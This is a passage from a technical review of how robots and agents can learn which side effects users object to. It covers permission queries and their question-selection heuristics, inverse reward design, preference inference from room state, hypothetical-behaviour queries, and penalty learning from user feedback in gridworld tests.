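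The robot updates both lists after each answer. When the user frees a feature, the robot crosses off every IIS that contains it and removes the feature from the routes, since the robot no longer needs that permission. When the user locks a feature, the robot crosses off every route that needs it and removes the feature from the IISs. A safe plan exists if the list of IISs becomes empty, and none exists if the list of routes becomes empty.

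| Answers so far | Permissions each open route still needs | IISs left |
|---|---|---|
| None | door and left box; door and right box | door; left box and right box |
| Door free | left box; right box | left box and right box |
| Door free, left box locked | right box | right box |
| Door free, both boxes locked | no open route | (no safe plan exists) |

DomPolicies, the algorithm that lists dominating policies, supplies the routes, and the robot derives the IISs from them. Zhang and colleagues do this by taking every set of relevant features that has exactly one feature in common with each route. That condition is too strict and misses some IISs. Suppose there are four carpets and three routes. The first route crosses carpets 1 and 2, the second crosses 2 and 3, and the third crosses 3 and 4. Locking carpets 2 and 3 blocks every route, and freeing either one would reopen a route, so the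 two carpets form an IIS. The condition excludes this set because the second route crosses both carpets.

A robot with permission for carpets 1 and 4 would therefore cross off every IIS on its list and stop asking, although it still cannot use any of the routes. The linear program would fail to find a safe policy, so the robot wouldn't dirty a forbidden carpet, but it would give up when one more question might have helped. The correct condition is that an IIS shares *at least* one feature with every route, and would no longer do so if any feature were removed from it. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation between sets of conflicting goals and the ways to resolve the conflicts.

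### Two rules for choosing the next question

The number of IISs that permissions have covered and the number of routes that refusals have covered are both *adaptive submodular*. This means the expected progress from asking about a feature never increases as the robot receives other answers. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) introduced the property and showed that, where it holds, always taking the step with the largest expected gain does nearly as well as the best strategy.

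If the robot knew that a safe plan existed, it could ask about the feature it expects to cover the most IISs. If it knew that none existed, it could instead ask about the feature it expects to cover the most routes. It doesn't know whether a safe plan exists, so Zhang and colleagues propose two rules that combine the aims of finding one and ruling one out.

The *set-cover heuristic* adds up the expected shares of the two lists that a question would cross off:

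score = p · a/A + (1 − p) · b/B

Here p is the probability that the feature is free, A is the number of IISs left, and a is the number of those that contain the feature. B and b are the same counts for routes. With probabilities of 0.5 for the door and 0.6 for each box, the door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75 and each box scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot correctly asks about the door first. With probabilities of 0.9 for the door and 0.1 for each box, the door scores 0.55 and each box scores 0.5. The robot again asks about the door first, but this is now the wrong choice and leads to 2.71 questions on average.

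The *inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic* estimates how many questions remain:

ICR = P(safe) · A / max(p · a) + P(none) · B / max((1 − p) · b)

P(safe) is the probability that a safe plan exists, and P(none) is the probability that none does. Each maximum is the largest number of IISs, or routes, that the robot can expect to cross off with its next question. The formula treats every later question as making the same progress. For each feature, the robot calculates the ICR if the user gives permission and if the user refuses, averages the two weighted by the probability of each answer, and asks about the feature with the lowest result.

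In the 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 case, this gives 3.33 for the door and 1.21 for a box, so the robot starts with a box and needs 2.09 questions on average. The true numbers of further questions are 1.71 and 1.09, so the estimate for the door is far too high, but the ranking is right. The rule takes more computation than the set-cover heuristic because the robot has to find P(safe) by checking every way the user might divide the remaining features.

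A guarantee for the set-cover heuristic follows from an earlier result, although Zhang and colleagues thought one would be difficult to prove and left it to future work. *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik, 2013) uses a greedy rule for shrinking the product A · B. A permission reduces this product by a · B and a refusal by b · A, so the expected reduction is p · a · B + (1 − p) · b · A. Dividing by A · B gives the score above, so the two rules always choose the same question when every question counts equally.

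On average, their rule needs at most 1 + ln(k · d) times as many questions as the best strategy, where k is the number of IISs at the start and d is the number of routes. In the example, which has two IISs and two routes, the limit is 2.4 times, and the heuristic's worst result above was 2.71/2.09 = 1.3 times the optimum. With 100 IISs and 10 routes, the limit is 7.9 times, which is too loose to be much use to a designer.

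The guarantee also requires independent features, so it doesn't apply if a user who allows one box is likely to allow the other too. Golovin and Krause had claimed a similar bound for more general problems, but *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) disproved it with a counterexample. Harris and Nagarajan note that the bound for independent items still holds.

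### How the rules performed in simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested the rules on a 6 by 6 grid like the one in their 2018 paper, with five randomly placed walls added. In the first experiment they used 10, 12 or 14 carpets, drew each carpet's probability of being free at random between 0 and 1, and ran 200 trials per setting.

Both heuristics came close to the optimal number of questions, and the inverse-coverage-ratio rule came closer. Computing the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, and both heuristics were much faster. The inverse-coverage-ratio rule needed only slightly more computation than the other heuristic at this size, so it was the better choice.

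A second experiment kept the 14 carpets but drew the probabilities from narrower ranges, such as 0 to 0.5 or 0.1 to 0.6. A rule based only on covering the IISs did well when most carpets were likely to be free, and one based only on covering the routes did well when most were likely to be locked. Another rule chose questions by how likely they were to settle whether a safe plan existed. It had nearly matched the set-cover heuristic in the first experiment but was much worse in some of these ranges. The two combined heuristics did well throughout, which matters to a designer who can't predict whether users will be permissive.

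The largest test used a 10 by 10 grid with 40 carpets. The search was limited to five seconds, so the lists could be incomplete, and an empty list no longer proved anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore solved the linear program after each answer to decide whether to stop. They could not compute the exact optimum, so they compared the heuristics with an oracle that already knew the user's permissions and asked only the questions needed to prove the outcome. The inverse-coverage-ratio rule again came closest to the oracle. No real strategy could match the oracle, so the gap overstates the room for improvement.

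In all these trials the robot had the correct probabilities, but a robot in a new house would not. Wrong probabilities lead to unnecessary questions but don't make the robot less safe, because it relies only on the user's answers when it decides that a plan is safe or that none exists. If the robot assumes probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 when the true ones are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, it asks about the door first and needs 2.71 questions on average instead of 2.09.

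A robot might get better starting estimates from what the user has already taught it. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot identifies which features the user's earlier teaching covered poorly and asks about those. In simulation, this improved on a standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. The method learns preferences between behaviours rather than permissions, so it would need some adapting.

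The lists don't work for some layouts. If there are 20 routes and each crosses two carpets that no other route crosses, an IIS contains one carpet from every route, so there are 2²⁰, or over a million, IISs. Deshpande and colleagues prove that no scoring function of this kind can give a good guarantee for such layouts. But Ünlüyurt describes a fast exact method for routes that share no features, which works through one route at a time. A builder should check whether the routes share features before choosing a method.

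In a larger environment, the agent may not start with a list of features. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help when some mistakes are irreparable. In general, any such agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the agent can learn how the mentor behaves, it can use an algorithm whose rate of asking falls towards zero and whose performance approaches the mentor's. The agent still never gets a proof that a whole plan is safe before it starts.

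### What to do when every route is blocked

Once the robot has proved that no safe plan exists, Zhang and colleagues have it stop and tell the user that it cannot reach the goal safely. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, object that stopping is unsuitable when some side effects are unavoidable and the agent should do its job while minimizing them. In their example, a robot has to push a box across a room with a rug in it. If going around the rug takes ten times as long, the user may prefer some dirt on the rug. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues add that users may accept a side effect once they learn that it is unavoidable.

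Whether the agent should stop depends on what the user meant by "locked". If the agent must never change a locked feature, as Zhang and colleagues assume, stopping is the only correct response. But a user who is asked "May I dirty the carpet?" will probably say no if there might be another way. The same user may well prefer a dirty carpet to a light that stays on all night. The user answered before either the user or the agent knew that crossing the carpet was the only way to reach the switch.

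The objection is therefore strongest against an agent that stops without going back to the user. Saisubramanian and colleagues' own alternative puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as a set loss of performance allows. They consider this approach unsuitable for safety-critical harm. If the open door could let the cat out, the robot should stop. Stopping causes little disruption because the robot asks its questions before it moves, and it can then return to the user with the new information.

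The robot already has the information it needs for that conversation. It can list the features the user has refused on each route, then drop any route whose list includes everything on another route's list. The remaining lists are the smallest concessions that would open a route. If the user has refused both boxes, the choice is between the left box and the right box. If the robot hasn't asked about the door yet, it should mention in the same message that either route also needs the door. Otherwise the user might give way on a box and then refuse the door, which would leave both routes blocked.

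Fouilhé and colleagues built a planning assistant that explains conflicts in this way. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are at the same time. If the parent asks how to find time to cook, the system computes that the match must be dropped, and a language model puts this into words. In a pilot study, people often struggled to think of questions for the system, so the researchers made it suggest some.

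Two other systems from 2026 also offer the user ways to resolve problems with a request. When a request is impossible, the trip planner in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) looks for the smallest change that would make it possible, such as a higher budget or a shorter stay. It plans the whole trip with each change before offering it, so every option comes with a working plan. *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (2026) presents the options for all conflicts at once, so the user can settle them in one exchange.

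An agent could instead guess which refusal the user cares about least, but this doesn't work well yet. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tested small language models on 122 car searches in which no car met all of a simulated customer's requirements. The model had to infer from the conversation which requirement mattered least and drop it. The most accurate method chose correctly 56% of the time. A wrong guess about a refusal is worse than a poor car recommendation, because the robot then does something the user has told it not to do.

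Asking again makes users who meant their first refusal repeat it. The agent could let users mark a refusal as final the first time. It would then leave that feature out of later offers, and stop without asking again if every plan depends on it.

The user can change the house instead of the permissions. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this *environment shaping*, and it can remove side effects that the agent could not otherwise avoid. Amazon, for example, covered skylights in its warehouses because glare was interfering with its robots. Saisubramanian and colleagues also cite studies in which people were generally willing to make such small changes. In the house with the light switch, the user could roll up the carpet or shut the cat in another room, and the robot could suggest either change if its model included it.

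## Inferring what the user values and asking about hypothetical outcomes

So far the robot has asked for permissions, which the user gives or refuses. It could instead keep a probability distribution over *reward functions*, the different ways the user might score its actions. Suppose the route to the light switch crosses a surface the robot has never seen. The user may not mind the robot crossing it, may mind a little, or may mind a lot, so the robot gives equal probability to penalties of 0, 1 and 10 for crossing. A detour around the surface has a penalty of 3.

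A robot that treats unknown features as locked takes the detour. So does a robot that weighs the penalties by their probabilities, because the average penalty for crossing is (0 + 1 + 10) / 3 = 3.67. A robot that plans for the worst case, a penalty of 10, also takes the detour. In two cases out of three the detour is a waste, so an answer from the user could still help.

Before it asks anything, the robot can estimate the penalties and their probabilities from the reward that someone has already written for it and from the state of the house.

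### What a written reward leaves open

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, but only in the situations the designer was thinking of. They assume that the designer probably chose a reward that makes the robot behave well in a training environment:

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the list of weights the designer wrote, one per feature, w\* is the list of true weights, and M is the training environment. ξ is a route the robot would take in M if it followed w̃. φ(ξ) adds up the features along that route, such as the number of steps on grass, so w\* · φ(ξ) is the route's true value. E averages over the routes the robot might take. The number β describes the designer's skill: at zero the designer picks a reward at random, and at high values almost always picks the best one. Bayes'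 rule then gives the probability of each possible list of true weights:

P(w\* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w\*) · exp(β · w\* · φ̃) / Z(w\*)

P(w\*) is the probability of w\* before seeing the written reward, and φ̃ is the average of φ(ξ) when the robot follows w̃ in training. Z(w\*) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Z(w\*) takes the most computation because the robot has to plan for each of those rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

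Suppose the training environment is a garden where the robot can take 4 steps over the grass or 6 along a dirt path. The designer could have written a reward that leads to either route, and chose one that leads to the path. Assume that β is 1 and that the robot initially assigns equal probability to penalties of 0, 1 and 10 for crossing the grass. If the true penalty were 0, the designer would choose the path 12% of the time, since 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12. The figure is 27% for a penalty of 1 and almost 100% for a penalty of 10. After seeing the reward, the robot should therefore give the three penalties probabilities of 9%, 19% and 72%.

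The garden contains no lava, so every route through it has a lava count of zero. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z, and the robot's beliefs about lava don't change (assuming they did not depend on its beliefs about grass). This holds even if the designer's reward explicitly gives lava a weight of zero. The same is true of the unseen surface on the way to the switch.

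Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the written reward literally would drive through the lava if that was the shortest route. A robot that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case reliably went around the lava, as long as it had a sensor reading for each type of terrain.

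In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, none of which stood for lava. The simulated designer fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target terrain, and the robot avoided lava about as well as before. When the reward used the output of a terrain classifier instead, all methods did much worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to misclassify at least one lava cell as the target. No human designers took part in the experiments.

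The planning rule matters as much as the inference. A robot that maximises average reward plans with the mean reward function, so it ignores how uncertain it is. A robot that plans for the worst case can consider the whole route at once or each step separately. Suppose a route crosses two new surfaces, and the robot thinks that one carries a penalty of 10 and the other none, but doesn't know which. The worst case is 10 for the whole route, but 20 if the robot assumes the worst at each step. If a detour carries a penalty of 15, the robot that considers the whole route crosses the surfaces, and the one that considers each step takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version much more robust, probably because they approximated the distribution with a limited sample of reward functions. Such a sample is more likely to include a bad case for each surface than a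 single reward function that is bad for all of them.

A worst-case planner also needs a sensible zero point for its features. If someone shifts the features so that one action has zero for all of them, that action scores zero under every possible reward and beats any alternative that scores below zero under even one. Average-reward planning does not have this problem, because a constant shift affects every option equally. Of the zero points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average features from training worked best. With that zero point, the robot falls back on routes like those it took in training.

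The robot also avoids new things that the user would like. In the paper's example, it would stay away from a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem.

### What the state of a house reveals

People leave evidence of what they want even if they have never written a reward function. Shah and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the middle of the room. The user has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which is evidence that the user doesn't want it broken.

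As a simplified example, suppose the user has crossed the room five times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. A user who didn't care about the vase would have left it intact with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, while a user who did care would certainly have left it intact. If the robot initially considered both kinds of user equally likely, it should now assign a 97% probability to the user caring. The robot can't learn in this way whether the user cares about a carpet if walking on it leaves no visible mark.

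The full algorithm does this for every possible history of the room:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ), summed over all histories that end in s₀

Here s₀ is the room as the robot finds it, and θ is a possible reward function for the user. The algorithm finds the θ that best explains the room, taking into account how likely each θ was beforehand, and adds it to the stated reward with a suitable weight. The robot then walked around the vase, although no one had written a penalty for breaking it. In another room, where some apples were already in a basket, it inferred that the user wanted apples and picked more.

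The robot that walked through a vase far from the user's usual path had been given the user's exact starting position. When Shah and colleagues withheld this information, the robot also considered histories in which the user had started at the purple door, from which the shortest route went through the vase. This added uncertainty about the past led the robot to leave the vase alone.

The robot also has to assume how long the user has been active. If its estimate is too long, it still learns what not to do, but it underestimates how much the user wants things done, because it infers that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps didn't want them very much. If its estimate is too short, it learns little. The algorithm also needs a complete model of how the room works and a hand-written list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) presents a successor that learns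 the features and simulates backwards from the present state, but concludes that the present state cannot completely replace other information about the reward.

More recent work applies the idea to tidying up. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 people arrange household objects in simulated pantries, fridges and other places. Models did better when they used both the person's earlier arrangements and the objects already on the shelves than when they used only one. People were also less consistent than the hand-written rules in earlier datasets, so a robot should be cautious about inferring preferences from where it finds an object. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) lets the robot decline to put an object away, whereas earlier methods assumed that every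 object had a place.

### Asking a designer to compare rewards

Once the robot has a distribution over reward functions, it can choose questions that narrow that distribution. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns reward design into a series of such questions. In the paper's example, a designer adjusts a shopping agent's reward until the agent picks the right flight, a nonstop one for $7. The designer also dislikes overnight flights, but the agent never wrongly picked one during training, so the reward doesn't account for them. Later the agent books an overnight flight because it is cheaper.

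The active version of inverse reward design asks the designer to choose between two rewards, one that would make the agent book a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it book an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the designer's favourite, but if the designer chooses the $8 one, the agent learns that it is worth paying more to avoid an overnight flight. The ordinary version misses this because it only learns which behaviour was best in training.

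*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) supports asking about second-best options. It studies a person who is still learning to act well and whose average shortfall against the best behaviour shrinks to zero. Watching such a person reveals, in general, only which action they prefer in each state. It doesn't show how much worse the other actions are, which an agent needs to know when the preferred action is unavailable.

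The agent picks the question with the largest *expected information gain*:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high if the agent can't predict the answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the true reward. This remaining uncertainty is high if the designer finds the question hard and answers almost at random. Without the second term, the agent would favour confusing questions.

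Information gain does not depend on what the agent will do with the answer. In the example with the unseen surface, the robot could ask, "Would you rather I crossed it than took the detour?" or "Do you mind at all if I cross it?" If the user answers without error, each question has one answer with probability 1/3 and another with probability 2/3, so each provides 0.92 bits. But only the first always leads to the right route. If the user says yes to the second, the penalty could be 1 or 10, so the robot takes the detour, which is the wrong route if the penalty is 1. The second question might be just as useful to a robot that will meet the same surface again with a shorter detour.

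Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on two tasks, picking flights and moving around a grid with hot and cold objects. The designer either chose from a short list of rewards or set the weights of a few features while the others stayed fixed. A real designer could set the weights by moving a slider and watching how the behaviour changes. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen lists led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Lists chosen by information gain did much better than random ones, and finding these lists with a greedy search worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random lists.

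The method can't learn about features that are missing from the training environment, because rewards that differ only in how they value such a feature lead to the same behaviour there. For example, it can't ask about lava in a garden without lava. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) addresses this by proposing new environments to the designer, choosing those that should reveal the most about the reward.

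### Showing the user behaviour that hasn't happened

An agent can also show the user what it might do, and so learn that an action such as driving off a cliff is bad without taking it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method for environments where the agent doesn't know which states are unsafe. The agent first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, then uses it to generate short sequences of behaviour. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and the agent plans with their average prediction.

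Ideally, the agent would show whichever sequence improves its later behaviour the most, but this is too hard to compute. ReQueST uses four simpler criteria and generates a separate sequence for each:

- *Highest uncertainty:* the networks disagree most about the labels, so an answer is likely to change their predictions.
- *Highest predicted reward:* if the user calls this behaviour bad, the agent has found a mistake that it would otherwise have exploited.
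- *Lowest predicted reward:* this adds examples of unsafe behaviour, which ordinary data seldom contains.
- *Greatest novelty:* the sequence is as different as possible from those already labelled, which helps early on, when the networks' uncertainty is not yet a reliable guide.

Another term rewards sequences that are realistic according to the learned model. Without it, users may see images they can't interpret. The best setting depended on the task. In a car-racing game, the agent learned most from fully realistic sequences, but in a simple navigation task it needed to imagine unreachable positions.

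In the navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square and then had to start from the opposite corner, near a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states and never entered the trap. Methods that asked only about places the agent had visited never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that this would happen, gave ReQueST a hand-written model of movement, and simulated all the users. When the agent started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse.

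The usefulness of each criterion also depended on the task. Leaving out the lowest predicted reward hurt results the most in the racing game, where the car seldom left the road unless the agent looked for such cases. In the navigation task, leaving out uncertainty was the only omission that made a difference.

ReQueST avoids unsafe behaviour while it learns the reward, but it also needs data to learn how the environment works. Reddy and colleagues collected this data by having the agent act at random, which can be unsafe. They suggested using safe demonstrations instead, and *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried this with real people. The agent sees a 3D arena from a first-person view and has to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens with a button. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off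 the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the learned simulator. Labelling took only another 10 hours. A contractor watched short clips and drew a curve to show how good each moment was, instead of choosing from three labels. The first 500 clips were random, and the agent generated the next 200. The agent used only two of the four criteria, the highest and lowest predicted reward.

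The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times in training, even in the best case. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and contractors caused all the training falls by mistake while exploring. Removing the clips of these falls from the data didn't make the final agent noticeably less safe. With three simple labels instead of curves, the agent collected barely one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed it eating one.

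These results show that people can supply the data, but they are weaker evidence that an agent can learn what individual users want, because Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors how to score the clips, including that being near the edge was bad. They also note that the method depends to some extent on the existence of nearly unsafe states. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. And 94% of the human effort went into exploring safely, which may be much harder in a real kitchen and harder still with a helicopter.

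### Newer versions with real users

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) changes how the agent gets its clips. ReQueST repeatedly makes users wait while it generates new clips and retrains its networks. In the new method, DROPJ, a user spends a few minutes driving a car in the learned simulator and is free to crash it. DROPJ then shows the user pairs of clips from these drives and asks which one they prefer and why. In experiments with real users, this took much less computation than other ways of generating clips.

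The agent uses the reasons to decide how strongly to learn from each choice. For example, it might treat a preference as certain (1 on a scale from 0 to 1) if the other clip was unsafe, but as 0.75 if the user just liked one clip better. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that such reasons could make the final agent safer, or make it focus more on a type of safety the user cared about, though performance or other types of safety sometimes got worse.

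Asking people for reasons can also make their choices more accurate. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people to compare two ways of driving and to name the feature that mattered most. In a small pilot study, people's comparisons were more accurate when they also named a feature. Basu and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been easier, because their method selected pairs that differed in only a few features.

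Merker and colleagues apply the lesson of inverse reward design to what a user has taught a robot by demonstration. The robot keeps its beliefs about features the user taught well and discards its beliefs about those taught poorly. This leaves it uncertain mainly about the poorly taught features, so choosing questions by information gain leads it to ask about them. The robot also tells the user which feature to focus on.

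In a study with 12 people, each change improved the reward that the robot learned from ten comparisons, and using both improved it more. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers told participants what the robot should care about. They also told the robot which features it had learned poorly, so the study doesn't test whether it can identify those features itself. Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. One participant was unsure how much priority to give it, and in simulations with one poorly taught feature, the learned reward got worse again after the first few explained questions. The answers showed how the user felt about that feature, but not how to balance it against the others.

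Similar methods are now used for language models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) estimates the uncertainty in a small final part of a reward model, with about 512 parameters, and uses that estimate to choose which comparisons to show people.

### Forbidding the unknown or weighing it

Both approaches take the detour in the example at the start of this section, but they make different choices as the detour gets longer. The penalty for crossing is still equally likely to be 0, 1 or 10.

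| Cost of the detour | Unknown changes forbidden | Worst-case planning | Weighing by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | detour | detour | detour |
| 4 | detour | detour | cross |
| 12 | detour | cross | cross |

If there is no detour, a robot that forbids unknown changes has to ask the user or give up. The other robots can weigh the penalty against the value of turning off the light.

Forbidding unknown changes requires no probabilities and no common scale for comparing dirty carpets with lost minutes. The robot can't cause harm by misjudging how much the user minds something. But it may take very long detours to avoid things nobody cares about, or ask about them. It also never does anything the user would welcome but hasn't mentioned.

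A robot with a distribution over rewards can make these trade-offs. It can also learn about several features from one answer, so permission to cross one carpet makes it more confident that it may cross the next. The robot therefore asks fewer questions, but it may learn a reward based on the wrong feature and repeat the mistake on the next carpet.

The main danger is that the robot's distribution leaves out the true penalty. Suppose the designer never thought of a penalty as high as 10, and the robot considers only 0 and 1. It then crosses in every row of the table. Worst-case planning doesn't help, because the worst penalty the robot considers is 1. Forbidding unknown changes still protects the user, as long as the surface is on the robot's list of features.

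Even a correct distribution can lead to a lot of harm. If a detour carries a penalty of 4, a robot that weighs the possibilities by their probability lowers the average penalty by 0.33 per house by crossing. But about a third of the users suffer a penalty of 10 so that the others can have theirs reduced by 3 or 4. That may be acceptable when the harm is a scuffed floor, but not when it is an escaped cat.

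The distribution can also be wrong because the robot misunderstands the answers. Suppose a user refuses to let the robot open a door when there is a 1% chance that the cat will get out. A robot that assumes people weigh outcomes by their exact probabilities would conclude that the user minds losing the cat at least 100 times as much as the inconvenience of keeping the door shut. But the user may be very averse to small risks. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) models this kind of risk aversion and recovers more accurate rewards from simulated risk-sensitive users, but doesn't test the method on people.

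A designer can combine the two approaches by forbidding severe changes until the user allows them and weighing mild ones by probability. Someone must decide in advance which changes are severe, but that is easier than putting a number on each one. The agent can also be cautious in choosing its questions. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the feedback that provides the most information in the worst case, instead of on average. This extends the caution of minimax regret to learning a whole reward function.

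## Learning a penalty from approvals, corrections and demonstrations

Instead of comparing reward functions or imagined drives, a user can watch what the robot does and react with a yes, a no, or "not like that". Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, use such reactions to learn a *penalty function*, an estimate of how much the user minds each action in each state. Their method has three steps:

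1. Collect feedback on particular actions.
2. Fit a model to the feedback, so that the agent can predict the penalty for actions nobody has commented on.
3. Plan again, using the predicted penalties alongside the original reward.

The agent starts without knowing that it has side effects, so it has no list of unknown features to ask about. The method leaves the agent's reward, which works well for the task, unchanged and keeps the penalties in a separate function. In *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), the same three researchers point out that redesigning the agent's model after every newly discovered side effect would require exhaustive testing before each redeployment.

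The fuller version of the method, which Saisubramanian and colleagues published in 2022, covers side effects that users dislike but can tolerate. It assumes that a side effect occurs immediately and every time the agent takes a certain action in a certain state.

### What the agent infers from each format

The most informative feedback a user can give is an exact penalty. The agent picks a state and an action at random, and the user replies with a number. With enough answers the agent learns the true penalties, but few people could say whether a dirty rug should carry a penalty of 5 or 7. Saisubramanian and colleagues include this format as an ideal case.

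The other formats don't provide numbers, so the agent records a penalty of zero for an acceptable action and a fixed penalty k for an unacceptable one. In the tests, k is the largest penalty in the problem, so the agent treats every action the user rejects as if it were as bad as the worst one.

Suppose a robot is pushing a box and has reached the edge of a rug. The user would mind a lot if it went forward over the rug, and a little if it went left over a doormat. The floor to its right and behind it is bare. The robot plans to go forward. The table shows what it would record if it asked for approval of each of the four moves, or if the user stopped it once and sent it to the right.

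| Move | True penalty | Strict approval | Lenient approval | One correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, over the rug | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Left, over the doormat | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Right, over bare floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Back, over bare floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With *approval*, the agent picks actions at random and the user accepts or rejects each one. A strict user rejects every action that has a side effect, so the agent can't learn that crossing the rug is worse than crossing the doormat. This does no harm as long as the agent can stay on bare floor. If it has to cross one or the other, it gives both the same penalty and takes the faster route. A lenient user rejects only severe side effects, so the agent learns that crossing the doormat carries no penalty, and asking the same user more questions won't change this. Users may also find it hard to judge a single move without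 seeing where the agent is going.

With *corrections*, the agent carries out its plan while the user watches. When the user stops it and names a better action, the agent records every other action in that state as unacceptable. In the example, one interruption therefore provides four labels, but the label for going back is wrong. If the user doesn't interrupt, the agent records its own action as acceptable. If every action has a side effect, the user names the least bad action, and the agent records it as harmless. The user also has to watch the whole time.

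With *demonstrations*, the user performs the whole task a few times. The agent compares each demonstration with its own plan instead of copying it, and wherever the two differ, it assumes that its own action has a side effect. The user doesn't have to supervise the agent, but people can depart from a robot's plan for many other reasons. For example, a user who walks around the left side of a table may have no objection to the right side. The agent also learns nothing about places the user doesn't visit during the demonstrations.

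The agent can also learn by *exploring* instead of asking people. It mixes random actions into its usual plan and receives the exact penalty for each action it takes. Saisubramanian and colleagues tried random actions 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. Because exploring a real street could be dangerous, they suggest using a simulator, but a designer then has to write the penalties into it and may get them wrong.

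### Tests on box-pushing and driving

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared the formats on two tasks, each with five layouts on a 15 by 15 grid. In the first, a robot pushes a box to a goal as fast as it can. The penalty is 10 for pushing the box over one type of surface and 5 for pushing it over another. In the second, a car can drive slowly at a cost of 2 per move or fast at a cost of 1. Driving fast through a puddle has a penalty of 5, or 10 if pedestrians are nearby.

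The agent generalised from the feedback it received with a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. For box-pushing, the forest used only the type of surface and whether the robot was pushing the box. For driving, it used the car's speed and the presence of puddles and pedestrians. The agent could make up to 7,000 queries, and the results are averages over 100 trials. The users were simulated and always knew the right answer.

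When a route without side effects existed, the agent needed the fewest samples if it learned from corrections, which provide several labels at once and concern states the agent actually reaches. Exact penalties and strict approval both greatly reduced side effects after about 500 random queries. Strict approval exaggerates mild side effects, but this made little difference because the agent could avoid all side effects. Lenient approval did worse because it did not flag the mild ones.

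Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but they often failed to prevent side effects, even when the agent received more demonstrations. The agent received too few examples of unacceptable actions and had no information about states outside the demonstrated routes, so when it planned again, it could choose a new route through one of those states. In other cases, the demonstrated route was longer than the agent was allowed to take.

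All three kinds of exploration did about equally well, although the agent mostly explored near its original route. That is where it needs to know about side effects, so seeing little of the rest of the grid didn't hurt its performance much.

The results changed when every route had a side effect, which Saisubramanian and colleagues tested only for box-pushing. Demonstrations now did as well as the other formats, though the paper doesn't explain why. Strict approval did worse because the agent needed to know which side effect was milder, so a designer who expects unavoidable side effects should ask users how bad each one is.

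The number of queries is a poor guide to how many a well-designed procedure would need. Box-pushing has only six combinations of the features that the forest uses, and driving has eight. Even if each action counts separately, there are fewer than a hundred cases to learn. An agent that picks its questions at random repeatedly asks about the same few cases. The tests also gave the agent the features it needed, and it did worse without them.

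### Limiting how much performance the agent gives up

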